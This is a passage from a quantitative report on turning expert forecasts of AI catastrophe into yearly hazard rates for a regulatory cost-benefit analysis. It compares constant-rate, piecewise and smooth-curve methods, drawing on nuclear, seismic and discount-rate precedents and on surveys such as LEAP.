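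The formula accounts for the fact that no catastrophe has happened, but not for anything else people have learned since 2022, such as how fast AI has advanced. The agency needs a newer forecast to include that information.

### Published conversions

The fullest set of worked conversions comes from a study of biology. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy, then a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, needed yearly risks and took many of them from the same 2022 tournament. The formula is the constant-rate conversion in discrete form:

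q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Here q is the risk in a year that begins without the event, so it nearly equals h when the risk is low. The tournament's biosecurity experts gave a 1.22% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030. Clancy converts this to 0.18% a year by counting seven years from 2023 to 2030. The start of 2023 to the end of 2030 is eight years, which would give 0.15% a year. Omitting a year changes the annual rate considerably when the deadline is 2030, but very little when it is 2100.

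For pandemics, Clancy calculates a separate rate for each interval between forecast dates. The experts' rate rises to 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050, then drops to 0.05%. A single rate based on their 10.25% risk by 2100 would be 0.14% a year, which implies a 3.7% risk by 2050, less than half of the experts' 8%.

Elsewhere the study does use one rate for the whole century. Clancy estimates the chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a useful guide, either because humanity dies out from something other than a pandemic or because AI transforms the economy. Based on the tournament's answers, that chance is 3.65% by 2100 for superforecasters and 30.1% for experts. Spread evenly over 77 years, these figures imply a 99.95% chance of avoiding such a change each year for superforecasters and 99.54% for experts. Clancy concedes that a constant rate "likely does not reflect"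 what the forecasters believed, but considers it good enough for adjusting the pandemic forecasts to account for worlds where AI or extinction had made them irrelevant. The adjustment raises the experts' pandemic risk by 2100 from 10.25% to 14.6%.

For the study's main model, Clancy sets these low rates aside and builds a higher one from three parts:

- Open Philanthropy's panelists for an essay contest on AI gave probabilities from about 10% to 45% that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would arrive by 2043. Over twenty years this is 0.5% to 2.9% a year, and Clancy uses 1.6%.
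- The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at one in six, with one in ten from AI. Clancy subtracts to get one in fifteen from everything else, and converts that to 0.08% a year.
- Economic history shows roughly one major break in growth every 300 years, which adds 0.3%.

The total is about 2% a year. Most of that is the chance that AGI arrives, and its arrival could turn out well, so an agency could not use the total as a rate of catastrophe. Clancy also treats Ord's figures as probabilities by 2100, whereas Ord gave them for the next hundred years. Over a full century, one in fifteen becomes 0.07% a year, and Ord's one in ten for AI becomes 0.105%. The AI rate is about a quarter below the rate in the running example, even though both start from 10%.

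### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has a standard calculation for the value of making a reactor safer, and it assumes a constant rate. In its handbook for regulatory analysis, the present value of the avoided harm is:

W = C × Z

Z is the value of the risk avoided in one year. To find it, the analyst multiplies the reduction in accident frequency per reactor-year by the radiation dose that an accident would give the surrounding population, and then by a dollar value for each unit of dose. C converts one year's value into a value for the plant's remaining life:

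C = (exp(−r × tᵢ) − exp(−r × t_f)) / r

Here r is the discount rate, tᵢ is the number of years until the plant opens, and t_f is the number of years until it closes. For a plant already operating, tᵢ is zero and the formula becomes (1 − exp(−r × t_f)) / r. Without discounting, C is the number of years the plant operates.

Suppose a new valve lowers the chance of a severe accident by one in 100,000 a year at a plant with twenty years left. The handbook's average for five reactors is about 200,000 person-rem per accident. A person-rem is one rem of radiation dose received by one person. The handbook values each person-rem at $2,000, but NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* page now gives $7,300. At the newer value, the valve is worth $14,600 a year. Multiplying by C, which is 15.0 at a 3% discount rate and 10.8 at 7%, gives a total of about $220,000 or $157,000.

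NRC describes Z as the risk in a "representative year", and the calculation works because one year at a reactor is much like another. The plant keeps the same basic design and the same neighbors. Engineers have observed many failures of pumps, valves and operators, so they can use those failure rates to estimate the accident frequency even if that reactor has never had a severe accident.

The formula also still counts the full yearly risk in year 20, without adjusting for the chance that the accident has already happened. This makes no practical difference when the risk is one in 100,000. For larger risks, an analyst can correct the formula by replacing r with r + h throughout, because a constant hazard reduces the value of later years exactly as a discount rate does. With a 75% risk by 2100 and a 3% discount rate, the correction lowers C for a twenty-year period from 15.0 to 12.8.

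### Earthquakes

US building codes draw on maps of the ground shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. As USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* explains, engineers often restate this chance as a return period, the average time between times the shaking exceeds that level. The return period is one divided by the yearly rate, so a 2% chance in 50 years becomes 50 / −ln(0.98), or about 2,475 years, and a 10% chance in 50 years becomes about 475 years.

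USGS warns against scaling the percentages directly. It calculates that a 10% chance in 50 years becomes about 63% in 500 years, not 100%; the exact formula gives 65%. USGS also suggests checking high probabilities against the historical record. An event with a 95% chance of happening within a given period should happen about three times, on average, in a period of that length. If the record shows nothing like that, the claimed probability is doubtful.

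The method requires earthquakes to be independent, so the mapmakers first remove aftershocks from the record. The remaining earthquakes fit a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a fixed average rate. The time since the last earthquake doesn't affect the chance of another. According to the 2002 Bay Area forecast, an earthquake in this model is as likely one day after the last one as two hundred years later.

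Seismologists know that a constant rate is wrong for a single fault, because an earthquake releases stress that has to build up again before the next one. USGS therefore also used the Brownian passage time model, in which the hazard rate is zero just after an earthquake, rises to a peak as stress accumulates, and then settles at a steady level. That level is 1/(2μα²), where μ is the average interval between earthquakes and α measures how irregular the intervals are. For a fault that slips every 200 years on average, with α at 0.5, the rate eventually settles at 1% a year, twice the constant rate of 0.5%.

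Field, Biasi and colleagues apply the same idea to all of California in *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*. They first estimate a long-run average rate for every fault, then adjust it for the time since the last rupture. They acknowledge that the data have not definitively confirmed that stress buildup explains large earthquakes, and they combine 5,760 versions of the forecast to reflect their uncertainty.

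The choice of model can matter more than the data. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) reports that a Japanese government committee now publishes two probabilities for a giant earthquake in the Nankai Trough within thirty years. One model gives 60% to 90% or more, and the other gives 20% to 50%. In both models the risk grows with time since the last earthquake, but only one uses measurements of how far the ground rose in past earthquakes. The committee could not say which was scientifically better. A constant rate based on the nine known earthquakes since 684 would give only about 17%, because it ignores the eighty years since the last one.

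### Whether the premises hold for AI

The argument for a constant rate assumes that the process that could cause a catastrophe works the same way every year, that the world's exposure to it stays the same, and that nobody learns anything that would raise or lower the risk. If all three assumptions are true, the risk in a period depends only on its length.

The assumption of a stable process is the hardest to accept for AI. A reactor changes little between its twentieth and thirtieth years, but developers replace their leading AI systems several times a year. In mathematics, AI has already advanced faster than the LEAP panel's median forecast. If the danger comes from what AI can do, the yearly risk is unlikely to be the same in 2046 as in 2027.

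Constant rates can combine into an overall rate that changes over time. Suppose AGI arrives at Clancy's rate of 1.6% a year, and a catastrophe can happen only after that, at a constant 0.36% a year. The total risk by the end of 2100 is 10%, as in the running example. But the overall rate starts at zero and rises as AGI becomes more likely to exist, so the window probability is 1.0% instead of 2.8%.

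Some models of AI risk depart much further from a constant rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff, a period in which AI advances rapidly past human abilities. Its baseline puts the probability of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff at 75%, a figure that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) traces to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of the takeoff, at a rate of about 4.2 per year. Spreading the same total hazard evenly from 2027 to 2100 would give a rate of 0.019 per year, less than a two-hundredth of that. The modelers chose these values, so they are not evidence that the risk is so concentrated, but they show that a constant rate would serve an agency badly if it found this account of the danger convincing.

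Exposure is also changing, as more people and companies rely on AI each year and give it more control over money, software and equipment. NRC's formula can handle one kind of changing exposure, because it counts no risk before a plant opens. An agency could do the same for AI. If systems capable of causing a catastrophe first appear at the start of 2037, the 10% is spread over 64 years instead of 74. The yearly rate rises to 0.165%, but only ten of those years fall within the analysis period, so the window probability drops to 1.6%. If the systems first appear in 2047, the window probability is zero.

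People will also learn how to make AI safer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research at the baseline level of effort reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. With these numbers, the yearly rate would stay constant only if advances in capability exactly offset the research by multiplying the hazard by 2.8 every year, and there is no reason to expect that for 74 years. The true effect of the research is unknown, because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes, nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

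An analyst who is unsure of the yearly rate should also lower the estimate after a long period without a catastrophe, because that period is evidence that the rate is low. If the rate were known and constant, the estimate for the next year would still be 0.142% after twenty years without a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers and seismologists have long records that limit their uncertainty about the rate, but an AI analyst has only forecasts, which disagree widely.

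### Whether a constant rate is neutral

An agency could accept all of these objections and still use a constant rate, because it adds no timing information that the forecaster did not supply and favors no year over another. Mathematics gives this some support, since every hazard curve that produces a 10% cumulative probability by the end of 2100 has the same average rate over the period, 0.142% a year, which is the rate the conversion gives. USGS calls the Poisson model "least-informative" and considers it appropriate when only the mean rate is known. A constant rate also leaves officials less room to choose a curve that makes their rule look good.

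The agency, however, needs the risk from 2027 to 2046, not the average from 2027 to 2100. Using the long-run average for those years assumes that 28% of the risk through 2100 falls in the analysis period. The conversion assigns the same 2.8% to a forecaster who expects the whole 10% in the 2030s and to one who expects it all after 2060, though the first would put the risk for the period at 10% and the second at zero.

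A probability can be spread evenly over the years in more than one way. An analyst can give each year the same hazard or the same probability as seen from today. The two methods give nearly the same window probability when the total probability is 10%, but when it is 75% they give 31% and 20%, respectively. An analyst could also spread the risk evenly over advances in AI capability instead of over years, which would put more of it in periods of rapid progress. Choosing between these units involves an assumption about what causes the danger.

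Some forecasters gave probabilities for several dates, which allows a direct test of the constant-rate assumption. The table compares each group's medians for the earlier dates with the probabilities implied by a constant rate fitted to its median for 2100. In each case, the event is AI killing more than a tenth of humanity.

| Forecast | By 2030, constant rate | By 2030, stated | By 2050, constant rate | By 2050, stated |
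|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.7% | 1% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.6% | 1% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 2022 experts | 1.3% | 0.35% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.22% | 0.01% | 0.77% | 0.73% |

The constant rate is more accurate for 2050 than its assumptions would suggest. It comes within about 10% of both groups' 2022 forecasts, though it is about a third too low for both LEAP scenarios. For 2030 it is unreliable in both directions, overstating the superforecasters' risk by a factor of 22 and understating the risk that LEAP's experts see if progress is rapid. An agency that has only one number for 2100 may have little choice but to start from 2.8%, but one that has forecasts for 2030 and 2050 would lose their information about timing if it used a constant rate.

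## Curves drawn through several forecast dates

An agency with forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 can preserve the forecasts' information about timing by using a piecewise hazard. This has one constant rate through the end of 2030, another from then through the end of 2050, and a third from then through the end of 2100.

### From three answers to three rates

To find the rates, convert each probability to a cumulative hazard, subtract to see how much hazard each period adds, and divide by the number of years in the period. If the probability is P₁ by date t₁ and P₂ by date t₂, the rate between them is:

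h = [ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)] / (t₂ − t₁)

The table applies this to the LEAP experts' answers for rapid AI progress, counted from the start of 2027.

| Period | Years | Probability by end of period | Cumulative hazard by end | Hazard added | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 4 | 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.25% |
| 2031–2050 | 20 | 5% | 0.0513 | 0.0412 | 0.21% |
| 2051–2100 | 50 | 10% | 0.1054 | 0.0541 | 0.11% |

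The analysis period covers the first four years and sixteen of the next twenty. Its cumulative hazard is 0.0101 + 16 × 0.00206, or 0.043, which gives a probability of 4.2% over the period. As a quick check, adding sixteen twentieths of the 4 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 to the 1% by 2030 also gives 4.2%.

"By 2030" here means by the end of that year, consistent with *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, where several of the 2030 questions close on 1 January 2031. The experts answered in May and June 2026, so a little of their 1% covers the rest of that year. Subtracting that part, assuming an even rate, lowers the window probability slightly, to 4.1%.

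For slow progress, the experts' answers of 0.08%, 1% and 2% give annual rates of 0.02%, 0.046% and 0.02%, and a window probability of 0.8%. The next table adds the 2022 tournament forecasts that Hadshar reports. Those forecasts start at the beginning of 2023, so the calculation drops their first four years.

| Forecast | Rate to 2030 | Rate 2031–2050 | Rate 2051–2100 | 2027–2046, piecewise | 2027–2046, constant rate |
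|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.020% | 0.046% | 0.020% | 0.82% | 0.54% |
| 2022 experts, over 10% of people die | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 2022 superforecasters, over 10% of people die | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| 2022 experts, extinction | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% | 0.88% | 0.78% |
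| 2022 superforecasters, extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% | 0.024% | 0.10% |

A constant rate fitted only to the 2100 answer is a third too low for both LEAP scenarios. It is about four times too high for the superforecasters' extinction forecast, because they put nearly all of the risk after 2050. The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers had median extinction forecasts of 0.0001%, 0.002% and 0.088%, so a constant rate overstates their window probability by a factor of about fourteen.

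In the running example, LEAP's rapid-progress answers have the required total of 10% and directly give a risk of 4.2% for the window. An agency that trusted another group's timing could multiply the 10% by the share of that group's risk that falls in the window. That share is 41% of the century's risk in the slow-progress answers, which gives 4.1%, and 6% in the superforecasters' extinction answers, which gives about 0.6%. The 0.6% figure is only a test of how late the risk could fall, since its timing comes from a forecast of extinction.

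### Smooth curves

Nothing about AI will change abruptly on 1 January 2031, but a piecewise hazard jumps on that date. An analyst who dislikes the jumps can fit a smooth curve instead. Engineers who study how machines fail often use the Weibull distribution, whose cumulative hazard is a power of time:

H(t) = (t/λ)ᵏ

The parameter λ sets the scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is above 1, the rate starts at zero and keeps rising, and if k is below 1, it starts extremely high and falls toward zero. The gamma distribution also has a scale and a shape, and its hazard rate can also rise or fall, but it levels off at a constant value.

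Neither distribution allows a hazard rate that rises and later falls. Four of the six forecasts in the table have that pattern, with the highest rate between 2031 and 2050. An agency might expect the same pattern if it thought AI would become dangerous before people learned to control it. The lognormal and log-logistic distributions allow a single peak, but they also have only two parameters, so they can't match three arbitrary answers.

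Plotting the logarithm of a Weibull curve's cumulative hazard against the logarithm of time gives a straight line with slope k. For LEAP's rapid-progress answers, the slope is 0.91 between 2030 and 2050 and 0.64 between 2050 and 2100, so no single Weibull curve fits. A curve drawn through the 2050 and 2100 answers gives a 1.6% risk by 2030 instead of the panel's 1%. It also assigns a 0.67% risk to 2027 alone, more than two and a half times the piecewise rate. No panelist gave a forecast for 2027, so the high figure comes from the formula, which makes a falling hazard highest at the start, when discounting reduces benefits least.

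Interpolation avoids this by passing through every answer. The piecewise hazard is an interpolation because it joins the cumulative hazards with straight lines. An analyst can instead join them with a power function of time between each pair of dates, or with a smooth cubic curve constrained never to fall. The table compares the window probabilities.

| Method | LEAP, rapid progress | LEAP, slow progress | 2022 superforecasters, extinction |
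|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise hazard | 4.2% | 0.82% | 0.024% |
| Smooth cubic through all dates | 4.4% | 0.85% | 0.021% |
| Power of time between dates | 4.3% | 0.77% | 0.015% |
| Weibull through 2050 and 2100 only | 4.5% | 0.89% | 0.020% |

The methods agree closely for LEAP because the analysis period ends only four years before a forecast date and they all spread the risk between 2030 and 2050 fairly evenly. But under rapid progress, the LEAP answers are consistent with any probability from about 1% to 5% for the analysis period, so agreement among smooth curves can't rule out a short period of much higher risk.

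Extending a curve past the last forecast is more error-prone than drawing one between forecasts. If the LEAP panel's forecasts had stopped at 2050, a Weibull curve through its 2030 and 2050 answers would give 13% by 2100 for rapid progress and 4.8% for slow progress, compared with the experts' answers of 10% and 2%. An agency that has forecasts only to 2030 and needs yearly risks to 2046 could make the same kind of error. Keeping the rate at 0.11% a year after 2100 would bring the total for rapid progress to 19% by 2200, but once the curve matches the 2050 answer, nothing after 2046 affects the window probability.

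### What a reanalysis of AI timelines found

The best evidence on how much the choice of curve matters comes from forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities, not forecasts of catastrophe. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers each gave three date-probability pairs for milestones such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Earlier analyses fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

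A gamma curve can match two points exactly but not, in general, three. The earlier analyses chose the curve that minimized the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that when no curve matched all three points, this method often matched two and fit the third very poorly. The poorly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

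Adamczewski recommends log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, or better still a flexible curve that passes through all three points. The flexible curves are proprietary, though anyone can download the ones fitted to this survey. Neither change moved the combined forecast much, and neither did replacing the gamma with the Weibull or with a three-parameter generalization of the gamma. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding why the effect was so small.

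An agency should be cautious about applying this result to catastrophe. Adamczewski's combined curve averages the errors of many individual fits, while an agency that fits one curve to a panel's medians has only one fit. The headline results also cover the middle of the distribution, from a 20% to an 80% chance, whereas all of the catastrophe forecasts lie in the bottom eighth and most lie in the bottom twentieth. LEAP's researchers fit gamma and similar curves to panelists' 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for other questions, and warn in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the results may be less reliable outside that range.

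Squared error works especially badly with very small probabilities. The superforecasters gave 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. A curve that gave 0.01% by 2030 would be wrong by a factor of 100, but squared error would penalize it no more than a curve that gave 0.39% by 2100. Log loss is better, but it still treats the hundredfold error as about equal to giving 0.47% by 2100. If the agency wants a proportional error to count equally at every date, it should compare the logarithms of the cumulative hazards or use a curve that passes through the answers.

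Choosing the gamma over the Weibull makes almost no difference here, because both begin as a power of time and these forecasts cover only the early part of each curve. Either curve, when fitted to the superforecasters' 2050 and 2100 answers, gives a probability of about 0.0013% by 2030, thirteen times their own forecast for that year. The reassurance therefore holds reasonably well for the total risk over the analysis period when the probabilities are a few percent, but not for the risk in the first few years.

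Matching every forecast exactly isn't always desirable, because a superforecaster who entered 0.0001% may have meant only "almost impossible." If the true belief was 0.01%, the piecewise curve's probability for the whole window falls only from 0.024% to 0.021%, but the yearly risk before 2031 rises a hundredfold. An agency can therefore rely more on the total than on how it is divided among the early years.

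### Medians that belong to different people

A piecewise hazard treats the three medians as if one person had given them, but the median expert for 2050 may be someone other than the median expert for 2100. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | Risk added after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| B | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| C | 9% | 10% | 1 point |
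| Median | 5% | 10% | 1 point |

The medians for the two dates suggest 5 points of risk after 2050, but no member of the panel believes that, and two of the three put only 1 point there. Medians can overstate or understate the risk between dates. They can't produce a negative hazard rate if the same people answer for every date and nobody's probability falls as the deadline moves later, because then the medians can't fall either.

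An agency that has the individual answers can avoid the problem by converting each person's forecasts to a curve before combining them, as Adamczewski does. It still has to choose between the mean and the median, and in the AI Impacts data that choice mattered far more than the choice of curve. If the agency has only the published medians, it should describe the piecewise rates as a summary of the panel, not as the view of a typical expert.

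### Combining LEAP's scenarios

The LEAP forecasts also depend on how fast AI advances by 2030. An agency that took the rapid-progress figures as its baseline would be assuming that rapid progress is certain. To get one baseline, it has to weight the probabilities for each date by how likely each scenario is:

P = w(slow) × P(slow) + w(moderate) × P(moderate) + w(rapid) × P(rapid)

In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person up to five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave gives medians for slow and rapid progress but not moderate progress, so the agency has to estimate the moderate figure as well as the weights.

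In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, experts forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. The average expert's answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The original report presented these answers as probabilities, which would make them seem usable as weights, but they are forecasts of panelists' choices.

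The first published objection, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), compares the question to an election forecast. A prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate's probability of winning. A report author defended reading the answers as probabilities, arguing that a panel's collective judgment can stand in for a truth nobody can measure directly. The author did agree to add that each scenario was only the best match of the three.

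The pseudonymous writer titotal explained this more fully in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 of 57 colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. Under the squared-error scoring that titotal says applied, the panelist's best answer is the average of those two shares, weighted by the 23% chance of rapid progress and the 77% chance of no rapid progress. That average is 37% of the panel (titotal gives 35%), well above the 23% chance the panelist gives rapid progress.

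The same reasoning can run backward. If s is the predicted share, a the share who would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and b the share who would choose it otherwise, the probability of rapid progress is:

w = (s − b) / (a − b)

With s at 23%, a at 90% and b at 10%, the probability is 16%. Raising b to 20% lowers it to 4%. Nobody knows what panelists assumed about their colleagues, and many probably answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was, as one superforecaster has said. A precise weight therefore can't be derived from the 23%.

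The Institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers told titotal that they wanted a question they could eventually score, and that the error did not affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points but still wanted to know what the experts believed. The proposed remedy was to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then add a question that researchers can score, such as how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice.

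A later LEAP question came closer to this form. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave 80%, and a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 if it happened at all. Multiplying these gives roughly 20% by 2039. The rapid scenario requires more, including highly capable robots, and must arrive nine years sooner, so 23% looks high for it. The comparison is loose because panelists could choose "rapid" as the best match even if progress fell short of the full description.

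Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide another set of weights in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each of the same scenarios the best match. The answers still depend on how respondents expect the panel to judge, but they are probabilities, and the researchers checked that each person's added up to 100%. The table shows the window probability under three assumptions about the missing moderate forecast.

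| Source of weights | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Moderate risk same as slow | Halfway between | Same as rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, predicted shares | 28% | 49% | 23% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The missing forecast for moderate progress affects the window probability more than the dispute over LEAP's question does. With any of these weights, changing the moderate-progress risk from the slow-progress figure to the rapid-progress figure raises the window probability by about 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points, while changing the weights moves it by no more than 0.6 points. An agency that could commission one more survey question should ask for the risk under moderate progress.

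The weights matter much less in the running example, which fixes the century's total risk at 10%. Nearly the same share of that risk falls in the analysis period under slow progress (41%) and rapid progress (42%). Unless the timing under moderate progress is very different, any weighting gives a probability of about 4% for the period.

Respondents gave all these weights before the autumn of 2026. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI rarely produces novel solutions to difficult problems, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results already contradict that part. The scenario also covers robots, creative work and office tasks, so a panel could still choose it as the best match in 2030, but it deserves less weight than these respondents gave it. Moving all the weight on LEAP's slow scenario to moderate progress would raise the halfway estimate from 2.4% to 2.9%.

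## Disagreement among forecasters and the average risk rate

The curves so far treat a panel as one forecaster, but panel members disagree, and their disagreement affects the timing of the pooled risk. Even if every member expects a constant hazard rate, the average of their forecasts has a hazard rate that falls over time.

### The hazard rate of a mixture

Suppose forecaster i expects a constant hazard rate hᵢ, and the agency gives that forecaster a weight aᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The pooled survival probability is the weighted average of the forecasters' survival probabilities:

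S(t) = Σ aᵢ exp(−hᵢt)

Dividing the speed at which this survival probability falls by the probability itself gives the pooled hazard rate, which is a weighted average of the forecasters' rates:

h(t) = Σ wᵢ(t) hᵢ, where wᵢ(t) = aᵢ exp(−hᵢt) / S(t)

The weight wᵢ(t) is the agency's initial trust in a forecaster, multiplied by the chance which that forecaster gave to surviving this long, and rescaled so that the weights still add up to 1. A long stretch without a catastrophe is more likely under a low rate, so weight moves toward the forecasters with low rates. Differentiating the formula shows how fast the pooled rate falls:

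h′(t) = −Σ wᵢ(t) (hᵢ − h(t))²

The sum is the variance of the forecasters' rates, so the pooled rate falls faster when the forecasters disagree more and stays constant only if they all agree. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) covers the case of two rates, in which the pooled rate falls toward the lower one.

Suppose half the forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% a year and half put it at 1%. The first group's rate implies a 0.7% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100, and the second group's rate implies a 52% chance.

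| Date | Weight on the 1% group | Pooled hazard rate per year | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 50% | 0.51% | 0% |
| End of 2046 | 45% | 0.46% | 9.2% |
| End of 2100 | 32% | 0.33% | 26.5% |

To get the correct window probability of 9.2%, an agency has to convert each forecast separately into a probability of catastrophe in each year, then average those probabilities across forecasts. If it saw only the pooled 26.5% and converted that at a constant rate, it would get 0.42% a year and a window probability of 8.0%, which is too low. Averaging the two rates first gives 0.505% a year and a window probability of 9.6%, which is too high, and raises the total by 2100 from 26.5% to 31.2%.

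The errors always go in these directions when the individual rates are constant and the analysis period is shorter than the forecast period. If the forecasters expect the rate to rise as AI advances, the pooled rate may rise too, but more slowly than the average of their individual rates.

### What the falling rate means

In the example, the true rate is either 0.01% in every year or 1% in every year. The pooled rate falls only because each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower rate. An agency that reviewed its rule in 2046 would find the pooled rate about a tenth lower than in 2027. That drop would not mean the danger had shrunk, because the agency should still put a 45% probability on an unchanged rate of 1%.

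Engineers have made this mistake with machines. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the statistician Frank Proschan's study of failures in 17 air-conditioning systems installed in Boeing 720 airplanes. Each plane's record fitted a constant failure rate, but because the rates differed between planes, the pooled record showed a falling rate, as if the equipment improved with age.

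A falling hazard curve doesn't show why the hazard is falling. Death rates fall steeply after birth, and *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) reproduces that fall with a model in which each person's early-life risk is constant but differs from person to person. Survival data for the whole population can't distinguish this model from one in which each child's risk declines. Forecasters of AI catastrophe don't even have population data, because there is only one world to observe. An agency that reports a falling hazard rate should therefore state whether it expects the danger to decline or expects to learn that the danger was always lower than first estimated.

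A single forecaster who is unsure of the rate is in the same position as a divided panel. Suppose a forecaster gives nuclear war a 1% chance in the next year. If the rate were known to be 1% every year, the chance of war within a century would be 63%. But the forecaster doesn't know the rate, and would presumably lower the estimate after decades of peace. Under one common model of the uncertainty, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 1/(100 + n) after n peaceful years, which falls to 0.67% after fifty years. The chance of war within the century is then 50%.

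For AI, the conversion is usually the other way, from a long period to a short one. The total risk over the long period is fixed, so uncertainty about the rate shifts more of that risk into the early years. The next table shows four panels whose forecasts average 10% by the end of 2100, as in the running example.

| Forecasts by end of 2100 | Hazard rate, start of 2027 | Hazard rate, end of 2100 | 2027–2046 |
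|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 10% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| Half 1%, half 19% | 0.15% | 0.14% | 2.9% |
| Three quarters 1%, one quarter 37% | 0.17% | 0.12% | 3.1% |
| Nine tenths 1%, one tenth 91% | 0.34% | 0.05% | 5.0% |

Moderate disagreement among forecasters hardly changes the window probability. The probability rises a lot only when a small minority is nearly certain of catastrophe, because that minority expects much of its risk within twenty years. Under these assumptions, 2.8% is the lowest possible figure, which is another reason not to treat a constant rate as neutral.

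### The parallel with discount rates

Weitzman (1998) derived the same result for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. If nobody knows which interest rate will apply in the distant future, the value today of a future dollar is the average of its values under the possible rates, and the rate implied by that average falls over time toward the lowest one. The algebra is the same as for the mixture hazard, with the discount factor in place of the survival probability. Weitzman advised averaging discount factors rather than discount rates, and an agency pooling risk forecasts should likewise average survival probabilities rather than hazard rates.

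The rate falls faster when experts disagree more. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, give an example with two experts and a payment 100 years away. If the experts choose discount rates of 3% and 5%, the pooled rate is 3.6%. If they choose 1% and 7%, which have the same average, it is 1.7%.

Freeman and Groom also object to applying this method to every survey. Weitzman had asked 2,160 economists what rate to use for climate projects, and their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. If the economists disagreed about ethics, polling more of them would not reduce the disagreement, and the pooled rate could fall steeply over longer horizons. If they were all estimating the same future interest rate, their errors would partly cancel, and the pooled rate would fall much more slowly. Even if the survey contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the rate for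 a payment 400 years away would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method.

The rate of AI catastrophe is a matter of fact, which seems to favor the second interpretation. It treats the forecasts of 0.01% and 1% as noisy estimates of one true rate, so a large enough panel would justify a nearly constant rate of 0.505%. But errors cancel only if they are largely independent, and the disagreement about AI doesn't look like random noise.

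The best evidence on this comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Eleven concerned participants and 11 skeptics worked together for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%.

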